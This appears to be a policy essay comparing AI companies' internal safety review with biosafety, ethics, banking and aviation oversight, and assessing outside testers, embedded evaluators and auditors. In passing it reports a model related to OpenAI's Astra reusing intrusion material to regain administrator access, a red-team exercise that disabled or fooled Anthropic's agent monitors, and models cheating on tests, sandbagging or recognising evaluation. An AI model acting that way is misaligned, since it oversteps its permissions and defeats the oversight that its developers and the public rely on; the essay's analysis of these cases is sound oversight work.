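The other objection is that all this came too late. eWeek argued that the models' abilities had advanced beyond OpenAI's means of detecting them. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Dan Shipper, the chief executive of Every, said that researchers inside the AI companies were worried because the problem was older and more widespread than they first thought. The technical report also supports the objection. On 19 July, a different internal model from Astra's family used material left over from the earlier intrusion to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. OpenAI stresses that this model differed from Astra in the later stages of training, which shape much of a model's behaviour. Even so, a closely related model had shown a worrying combination of skill and misconduct 19 days before the company announced its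 doubts.

Although OpenAI could reasonably answer that it acted within days of getting Astra's results, the framework requires protection for a Critical model throughout development, including before testing. Astra must have acquired much of its ability before the August tests, when OpenAI had not yet applied its strictest controls. How long Astra had that ability without those controls is not public. OpenAI now makes models like Astra pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, which moves one check earlier. The safety documentation for training runs that it proposed in late September would come even earlier.

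## How do review committees in other fields cope with gaps in expertise?

A dangerous test had already gone badly wrong before OpenAI set out to clarify who may stop such tests. Laboratories, hospitals, banks and aircraft makers have reviewed their own risky work for decades, and each field has some arrangement for cases where the reviewers lack a specialist. Both the arrangements and the evidence that they work vary a good deal.

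### Biosafety committees can send hard cases upward

An American university that does genetic engineering with money from the National Institutes of Health must have an institutional biosafety committee. The committee reviews experiments and decides how securely the laboratory must contain the organisms. According to the University of Kansas Medical Center's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) Committee Membership*, the committee needs at least five members who together have expertise in the technology and can identify risks to public health or the environment. At least two must have no other tie to the institution.

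NIH wants to replace these rules. Its August draft, *Request for Comment* (2026), keeps the five members and two outsiders but makes the other expertise required depend on the institution's research. An institution with a high-containment laboratory would have to give its biological safety officer a vote, and one that experiments on animals too large for sealed housing would have to appoint someone who knows how to contain them. The committee could use consultants to fill other gaps. It would also have to post its membership, minutes and incident reports on a public website, so outsiders could learn far more about a university's biosafety committee than they can about OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

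The draft also covers cases in which no local specialist could be confident of the answer. If an agent is too new to have an assigned containment level, the committee must petition NIH and wait for its authorisation before approving the work. NIH counts organisms that researchers design with the help of AI as novel agents. A committee must also ask NIH before it first relaxes containment for the two most dangerous groups of agents. NIH would publish its decisions. According to NIH's (2026) summary of the changes, committees could then approve lower containment for the same agents themselves.

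A separate system covers *dual-use research*, which has legitimate purposes but could also help someone cause harm. A new federal policy on such research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than 14 months. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly experiments that could make a biological agent more harmful and have serious consequences for society.

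Work that might fall under the ban needs two reviews. The institution must set up a panel of at least five people who know enough about the life sciences to judge such research and have no conflict of interest. The panel and the researcher send a risk assessment to a single federal review body, whose members must together cover fields from microbiology and clinical medicine to cybersecurity and law enforcement. Few universities could assemble that range of people, so it makes sense to have one such body for the whole country. The federal body was due by mid-October 2026, and the local panels are due by mid-January 2027. Research flagged as potentially dangerous remains paused until the federal body and the guidance for applying the policy are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The new system therefore has no track record yet.

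The new policy does address a weakness that company committees share: reviewers see only what someone chooses to send them. Researchers must first decide whether their own work might be dangerous, and they may not be good at this. Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, surveyed 127 life scientists at a prestigious American university and found that most fell short of what official guidance expects in managing risk. The policy allows the federal body to audit, each year, up to a quarter of the cases in which a researcher declared there was nothing to review. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

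### Experts who disagree about the same project

The best evidence on how dual-use reviewers perform comes from *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025). In 2021 the researchers recruited 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students of synthetic biology to assess up to four real projects from a student competition. Participants read several pages about each project, answered questions adapted from the government's guide, and rated the risk from 1 to 5. They also chose which of eight precautions to recommend, from more training to stopping the project.

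Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project, and on two projects their ratings covered four of the five possible scores. The researchers found no sign that the experts agreed with one another more than the students did. Two experts who had assessed the same project agreed on about 60% of the precautions, hardly more than the 58% or so expected by chance. That baseline assumes each person picks precautions at random at the experts' average rate of 2.4 out of eight.

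A five-person panel can easily miss a minority view. One of the eight experts who gave a view wanted to stop a project that used bacteria to make the drug psilocybin. If one in eight experts overall shared that view, 51% of randomly chosen five-person panels would include nobody who held it. For a project that used insects to spread protective viruses among crops, which two of eight experts wanted to stop, the figure is 24%. Nobody knows whether the dissenters were right. A randomly chosen panel would need 23 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one person who wanted to stop the psilocybin project, so a committee that wants to hear the minority view should seek it out. Greene and colleagues also suggest that members form their opinions privately and share them in full before any discussion, because a group that starts out in agreement tends to become more certain. The SAG could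 do this with very little extra work.

The study probably overstates how much experts disagree in practice. The experts worked alone and could not question the researchers. The projects were also probably borderline, because the investigators picked ones that had raised concern, from a competition that excludes the riskiest work. This may make the study more relevant to AI, since a model close to a capability threshold is also a borderline case.

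The new federal policy may make consistency harder still. It covers work with the "potential" for a dangerous result, meaning that people with relevant expertise would expect that result with a "non-trivial likelihood". This standard works best if those people roughly agree, and the experts in the 2021 study did not. They were given the government's definition of worrying dual-use research, and their estimates of how much current synthetic biology had the potential to meet it ranged from 3% to 100%. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (SEJ, 2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will cause confusion. Practitioners had made the same complaint about the policy it replaced. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) analysed a workshop with 45 practitioners, one of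 whom worried that two institutions would follow the same rules in quite different ways.

Many institutions are also short of staff. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 520 people in the United States who work on biosafety and biosecurity. Of the 392 who gave the size of their team, 87 worked somewhere with one such practitioner or none. Only about 7% spent at least three-quarters of their time on biosecurity, which deals with theft and deliberate misuse. An AI company with a dozen biologists may well be better equipped to consider misuse than an average university.

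The comparison with AI fails because the committees have different kinds of decisions to make. A biosafety committee usually places an organism on an existing scale of four containment levels, using decades of experience with similar organisms. The SAG has no comparable scale for deciding how to contain a model of a given ability. The federal policy also does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. An AI system could therefore design a dangerous virus without triggering a review until a scientist proposed to make it. The policy's main sanction is the loss of research grants, which would have little effect on a company funded by investment and sales.

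### Ethics boards have a veto, but nobody knows how well they use it

Research ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, review studies on human subjects. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2014) requires at least five members with varied backgrounds and enough expertise to review the institution's usual research. This requirement suits a hospital that runs similar drug trials every year, but it offers less protection when a new kind of research arrives. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), at least one member must come from outside the institution, and no member may review a project in which they have a conflicting interest.

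If the board lacks a specialist, it may invite one to help, but the specialist may not vote, so the members remain responsible for the decision. This arrangement works only if the board realises that it needs help. A board with no statistician might never notice that a trial is too small to answer its question.

Ethics boards have a binding veto, which AI companies' reviewers mostly lack. Under the same federal regulations, an institution's officials may forbid research that the board has approved, but they may not approve research that it has refused. At OpenAI, the chief executive may override the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in either direction.

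Boards can reach different decisions on the same protocol. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (2017) cites several earlier studies that found this. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, researchers sent the same application to 12 committees in England with the national authority's help, without telling members that other committees had it. The trial would have compared two common ways of giving blood transfusions to premature babies, and would have enrolled babies automatically unless their parents objected. After the researchers answered questions, nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it because they considered this form of consent invalid.

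More expertise would probably not have led those 12 committees to agree, because they disagreed about what parents are owed, and a specialist in newborn medicine has no special authority on that question. Similarly, two AI companies' committees could agree on how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen and still disagree about whether to release the model.

Ethics boards seem to lack the knowledge to review research on data and AI. In 2022 Agata Ferretti and colleagues published interviews with members of Switzerland's seven cantonal ethics committees, who had little experience of reviewing big-data research, too little expertise in data science, and no clear idea of how to reduce the risks. The interviews don't show how often members make mistakes. Security is another weakness. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, argued against relying on ethics committees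 and professional self-control to judge dual-use research in Germany. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) proposes giving committees training and access to a national advisory panel for contentious cases, much as American biosafety committees can consult NIH.

Ethics boards' success at protecting people is hard to measure. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found about 2,300 boards in the United States. Of the two agencies that oversee them, one aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and the other, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), averaged 133 inspections of all kinds a year. Inspectors checked whether boards had followed the regulations, but neither agency had assessed how well the boards protected people, partly because nobody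 had a validated way to measure it. The government has since held meetings on how to measure this, and GAO considers its recommendation on the subject fulfilled, although officials have not adopted any new measure. The FDA has calculated that visiting every board once in five years would take more than 300 inspections a year, about three times what it can do now.

An AI company that copied this approach would also focus its review on the wrong risks. Ethics boards exist to protect study participants, and under federal regulations they should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from the research. Those effects are most of the danger from a frontier model, and the people at risk from them never consented.

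### Banks define what a good challenge takes

Banks use statistical models to estimate things like how many borrowers will default. A wrong model can lose a bank a lot of money, so a separate group inside the bank usually checks each model before it is used, a process called *validation*. In 2011 American bank supervisors asked banks, in guidance known as SR 11-7, for *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by people who can find a model's flaws and get them fixed.

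The guidance gave three conditions for this, and technical expertise meets only one of them. Reviewers need competence, meaning the technical knowledge to criticise the model. They need incentives to do so, which are stronger when reviewers are separate from the model's developers and when their pay and the bank's culture reward criticism. They also need influence, which comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior management.

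On 17 April 2026 the supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the substance of effective challenge, which it now describes as the work of people with appropriate expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and the standing to bring about change. But it sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, though they may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

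A bank may bring in outside experts if it oversees their work properly. It remains responsible for checking models it buys, even when the seller will not reveal how they work. The guidance also allows a bank to use a model before validation is finished if it needs the model urgently, but good practice is to tell users about the model's limitations, restrict its use or watch it more closely. OpenAI similarly released Astra to a limited group first, although it had tested the model beforehand.

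Outsiders cannot calculate how often effective challenge succeeds, because banks keep their validation reports confidential. The best-documented failure happened at JPMorgan Chase less than a year after SR 11-7 appeared. In January 2012 the bank's model reviewers approved a new way of estimating how much its Chief Investment Office could lose on a bad day. The new method cut the estimate roughly in half. It ran on spreadsheets that staff filled by copying data by hand, and one formula divided by a sum instead of the average its designer had intended. The office's trades lost the bank about $6 billion that year.

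JPMorgan's internal task force reported in 2013 that the traders' unit had pressed for quick approval. It found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried as a result and may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws they could see. The reviewers had the competence to do better but would probably have needed more independence to use it. OpenAI's staff had a week to test GPT-4o in 2024, which raises the same concern.

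Banks also soon find out whether many of their models were right, an advantage that AI companies cannot copy. If a model predicts that 2% of borrowers will miss a payment this quarter, the bank can check when the quarter ends. The Federal Reserve treats comparing forecasts with results as a core part of validation. An AI company's committee that accepts a small risk of a catastrophic cyberattack may get no feedback for years, and it might have no clear evidence that it was wrong until an attack happens.

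The supervisors excluded generative AI and AI agents from the revised guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the supervisors plan to ask the industry for information about such systems. For now, American banks have detailed guidance on validating a model that scores loan applications, but this document gives them none on validating an AI agent that might soon process those applications.

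Effective challenge requires competence, incentives and influence, which match three of the four tests for internal review bodies. It has no separate condition for access, the fourth test, perhaps because bank validators can usually get the model and its documentation. Boeing's case shows the danger of having capable reviewers who each see only part of a system.

### Boeing's employees acted for the regulator

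Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the model as safe, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the FAA's behalf.

American law has long allowed the FAA to delegate design checks to employees of aircraft manufacturers. This is practical because the people who best understand a new aircraft usually work for the company that designed it. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Boeing had about 1,500 people in the unit that acted for the FAA. They needed suitable engineering qualifications and were supposed to put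 the FAA's interests first when they checked a design for it, but Boeing paid and supervised them.

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 the company extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents never presented MCAS as one complete function. The fragmented information made it hard to tell whether the system complied with the rules, and the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

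Some people at Boeing had noticed the danger. The US House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found that an engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test, though some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of it. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about MCAS having been extended to low speeds. That group then removed all mention of the software from its report on the training pilots would need.

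The international panel also saw signs that Boeing put "undue pressures" on its engineers who worked for the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by the House committee, 39% of respondents said they had experienced such pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These results are notable because the respondents' job was to represent the regulator, but they reflect employees' perceptions and can't show how many decisions the pressure changed.

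In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must approve each employee who will act for it, and these employees may speak to its staff directly. A company that interferes with them faces fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA may not delegate the review of a new safety-critical feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. That last rule keeps the FAA's own experts involved with the least familiar features, much as NIH reserves decisions about novel organisms for itself.

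The reforms have only partly worked. In February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit, leaving managers fewer opportunities to interfere. But managers could still retaliate against reviewers through pay and the ranking that decides who is furloughed first. An AI company's safety staff are vulnerable to similar retaliation, and could also lose their shares.

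Aviation still has advantages that AI developers lack. Engineers must keep the chance of a catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems to about one in a billion per flight hour, and they can estimate that chance from the known failure rates of parts. They also have a century of accidents to learn from. Regulators can ground an aircraft, as they did worldwide with the 737 MAX within days of its second crash. An AI company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall a stolen copy.

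### What an AI company lacks

Committees in the four fields are not expected to include every expert they might need. OpenAI is in the table as the company with the best-known procedure.

| Reviewers | Where missing expertise comes from | Whose standard they apply | Can managers go ahead after a refusal? | Who checks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety committees | Consultants; NIH for novel agents, under its draft | Federal | No | NIH, mainly through funding |
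| Ethics boards | Invited specialists without a vote | Federal | No | Federal agencies, with few inspections |
| Bank validators | Outside experts | The bank's own, within federal guidance | Possibly; the guidance asks for influence, not a veto | Bank supervisors |
| Boeing's authorised employees | The company supplies them to the regulator | Federal | No, only the FAA can certify a design | FAA |
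| OpenAI's SAG | Outside experts, if the group or company asks | OpenAI's own | Yes, unless the board steps in | EU AI Office in part; state attorneys general after a suspected breach |

OpenAI is not obviously worse off in the second column. It can afford almost any consultant, and it probably has better machine learning specialists than any regulator. The larger differences are in the other columns.

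Settled standards may matter most, because they reduce how much a reviewer has to know. A biosafety committee can start from an established assessment of how dangerous a familiar virus is, and an aircraft engineer works to a set limit on the chance of a crash. By contrast, OpenAI's reviewers use thresholds that the company wrote and can reinterpret, as it did when it decided that a clause on safeguards did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex. Anyone who disagreed with that reading had no outside authority to settle the question.

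AI companies could fairly reply that the science is too young for fixed standards. Genetic engineering was in much the same position in the mid-1970s. Scientists began with strict containment for experiments whose risks they could not yet estimate, and relaxed it as evidence of safety accumulated. Committees could apply the containment rules without knowing how dangerous the experiments were. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" rule is based on the same reasoning, but the company itself decides when the doubt has gone and what precautions are enough.

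Regulators have only a limited ability to check AI companies' judgments. The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers but may lack the staff to assess it. California can sue a company that breaks its own framework but cannot routinely inspect companies. Experience in older fields also suggests that having a regulator is not enough. Federal agencies visit few ethics boards and cannot tell how well any of them protects people. The FAA had far more engineers than any AI regulator, but it still certified an aircraft without understanding one of its most dangerous systems, because people who knew about the system did not share that knowledge.

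The other difference is who can overrule the reviewers, which has little to do with how young the science is. Universities made ethics boards' refusals binding because federal regulations required it, even though nobody could measure whether the boards judged well. An AI company could make its reviewers' refusals binding without waiting for better tests or a new law. It would then have to choose its reviewers more carefully, because a mistaken refusal would stop a launch.

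## Can outside evaluators and auditors supply what internal reviewers lack?

AI companies already ask outsiders to check their work, and in 2026 some of those outsiders began working in the companies' offices. There are three main kinds of outside reviewer, and they differ in how much they can see. Testers examine a model before its release, usually through an interface much like the one customers use. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access to its systems, records and staff. Auditors would check a company's safety claims against a standard, and could examine how it makes decisions as well as how its models behave. All three can add competence, and embedded evaluators and auditors can also improve access, but none of them has the authority to stop a release.

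### Tests before release

OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. The teams testing GPT-5 examined its skill at hacking, planning laboratory work, working alone for long periods, and deceiving or evading its overseers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company wrote that it had worked with the American and British government institutes and with private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Outside assessors of its o3 model received both early versions and the final launch candidates.

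This kind of testing mainly strengthens competence. A company with few biologists can use outside ones, and a government institute may employ people with the security clearances needed to grade answers about nuclear weapons. Outsiders also bring their own methods, which may fail for different reasons from the company's. In the earlier illustrative example, a second, independent test of the same quality lowered the risk from 7.7% to 2.7%. If a lack of time meant the outsiders' test caught only 30% of dangerous models, a second negative result would lower the risk only to 6.1%.

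METR complained that it had too little time to test o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores and warned that testing before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

Testers who see only the model must also take the company's word for much else. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of questions that METR gave OpenAI about GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging and uncovered many cases of cheating. METR could examine this reasoning for itself, but it had to trust the people who filled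 in the checklist.

A more basic problem is that the test comes so late. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can cause harm while only its developer's staff are using it, much of the risk depends on the controls around it, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI also never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, so a pre-release test would never have taken place.

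Outside testers report their findings to the company. OpenAI describes their tests as a supplement to those it runs under its Preparedness Framework, so the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) weighs a worrying result alongside other evidence. Outside testers can improve that evidence considerably, but they have no power to make the group act on it.

### Evaluators inside the company

In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators get access much like an employee's and usually work in the company's offices. Charnock and colleagues, a team led by the research organisation GovAI, identify METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first such assessment at a frontier AI developer. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents for serious misbehaviour.

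The researcher, playing a hostile model, found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. But in a progress report that June, METR (2026) said the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion depends on being able to read a model's reasoning, and OpenAI later found Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's.

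Anthropic has since fixed some of the flaws, and METR did not think any of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on its model at the time. The two sides therefore had little to argue about, so the pilot is a better test of whether outsiders can find problems than of how a company responds to findings it dislikes. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI and had found new vulnerabilities there too.

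A review committee could hardly have found these flaws by reading a safety case, because the staff who wrote it would have described how they believed the monitors worked. Embedded evaluators help most with access. They can read records that nobody thought to include in a summary, ask the engineer who wrote them to explain them, and handle material that a company would never send to another organisation's computers.

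Evaluators who work with several companies can make comparisons that an internal committee cannot. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk of misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies could approve which of their secrets METR disclosed, but they had no right to approve the report.

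### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The two companies then announced rather different terms.

Anthropic announced its arrangement first, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff received company equipment, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require some redactions. Two other evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

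OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed subject. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest public account of any of these agreements, so some of the terms in the table's last column apply to Transluce and may not apply to the others.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
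|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments of models and safety practices | Agreed questions about alignment, safeguards and monitoring |
| Access | Nearly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and staff; OpenAI decides on Transluce's further requests |
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can request delays; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
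| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information; METR can disclose whether this affected its findings | OpenAI can request cuts to confidential information; assessors can explain the effect |
| Disputes | METR can make its disagreements public | For Transluce, a company contact, then executives and the Safety and Security Committee |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it | Disclosure and cooling-off periods; OpenAI approves Transluce's staff |

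Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, writes that its access to OpenAI "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". From early December its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and read selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety case documents. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for the work. If OpenAI refuses a request for more access, Transluce will report the refusal and how it affected the conclusions.

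The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because the most alarming behaviour of 2026 came from such a model. But Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and may raise concerns with it directly. This could be the most useful term in the agreement, because it gives the directors evidence that does not pass through OpenAI's management.

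According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke models to attempt it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee's careless remark, but it could also keep the most revealing evidence private. For instance, nobody outside OpenAI knows why staff let the hacking tests continue on 27 June, and talking to employees might be the only way to find out.

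METR is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire also studies the internal workings of models, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

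Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised on 12 September. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI said the programme fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. The pilots may also lead to something better, as Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

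In September, OpenAI also published seven principles for outside assessors. One was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that the company's review was careless, because the public might not learn of it until after a launch.

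### Seven questions about the terms

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that companies and evaluators should settle before an embedded assessment begins. They focus on the risks of companies' internal use of AI, where they think outsiders most need to be on site.

| Question | What they recommend |
|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment |
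| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long does the assessment last? | Continuously; until that is feasible, repeated reviews of flexible length |
| When does it take place? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern it? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed in advance |
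| What does the public learn? | A detailed report at least every quarter, which the evaluator controls |
| Where do serious concerns go? | To a named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually the government |

The company would have to give evaluators any further information they asked for unless it had a specific reason to refuse and shared that reason with them. It would have a narrow right to redact sensitive material, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. It would also publish a response stating which recommendations it accepted, and report on its progress.

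Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to meeting these recommendations on access and duration. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has a clear route to the board, but it is a six-week pilot with selected evidence, which falls far short of continuous access.

Companies have some reasonable objections to hosting outside evaluators, who may see trade secrets by accident, uncover something that leads to a lawsuit, and take up engineers' time. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can vet the evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, limit what they take off site, and use standard contracts. Nuclear power stations, banks and food manufacturers already accept on-site inspection. But their inspectors usually have legal authority, whereas an AI company can end the arrangement if it finds the evaluators too troublesome.

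### Auditing a company's claims

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts verify developers' claims about safety and security, and compare the developers' practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including how well it protects its models from theft, how it uses them internally and how it makes safety decisions.

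That last item matters most for internal review. An auditor could ask for the SAG's records, find out which test results its members had seen, and compare their advice with what the chief executive did. The subjects OpenAI has announced for its four assessors don't include this. Of the three kinds of outside help, only an audit is designed to examine the review body itself, so it could in principle provide evidence on all four tests.

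Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust. Level 1 is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of the organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out important deception by the company only at Level 4, so any audit in the near future would leave that possibility open.

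Auditors' access would depend on the level, and could include a model's internal workings, the training process, how the company divides its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The most sensitive material might go only to a few auditors on the company's premises. Boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might get a summary. The conclusions would lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer held, which could happen within days of a change to a model.

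Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which might carry out such audits and so could benefit from demand for them. However, the paper also recommends policing auditors through an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. This body would be similar to the American board that oversees the accounting firms of listed companies.

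Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident for METR, thinks the science can't yet support the kind of auditing people are discussing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone can cleanly verify. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A company can report a good score on an alignment test without anyone knowing whether training just taught the model to pass it. An auditor who certified the score would make it seem more credible, even though it might mean very little.

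She is probably right about the hardest scientific claims. But an auditor can already check many of a company's other claims, such as whether the monitors ran on every test they were supposed to cover, and whether someone told the people restarting a test about the previous alert. In July 2026 OpenAI's answers on both points would have been embarrassing, and an auditor could have discovered them without a theory of misalignment. For now, audits seem more promising for checking whether a company follows its procedures than for judging whether its models are safe. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will also check compliance.

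### When an outside reviewer disagreed

Anthropic has let METR review its risk reports since 2025, and METR has publicly disagreed with it more than once. For the first review, METR (2025) received an unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal criticism of it, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. In a later review, of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also assessed whether the publicly stated reasons for the redactions were good ones, which gave readers who could not see the redacted passages a second opinion on those reasons.

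A sharper disagreement followed over Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR asked more than two dozen questions about the text and read a draft internal review before issuing this second review, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make in the public version. In March, METR had similarly reviewed one version of the sabotage report and then a revised one.

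These reviews are useful in much the same way as a good journal referee's. They led Anthropic to explain itself better, and a company that expects an outsider to read its argument has a reason to write a better one from the start. But the known changes were to documents, and none of these reviews is publicly known to have delayed a release or led Anthropic to withdraw a model.

The two organisations disagreed again over Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

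The wording of Anthropic's estimate helps to explain the disagreement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

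Anthropic's public statement may well have been true, since 1.97 is less than two. But a director who read it would not have learned how close the number was to two or how uncertain the company was. Under OpenAI's "cannot rule out" rule, a threshold of two would have counted as crossed. METR noticed the difference because it could read both versions.

The disagreement became public on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it concerned, which is a long delay for an early warning. METR's private comments may have reached Anthropic's decision-makers sooner, but the public could not pressure the company in the meantime.

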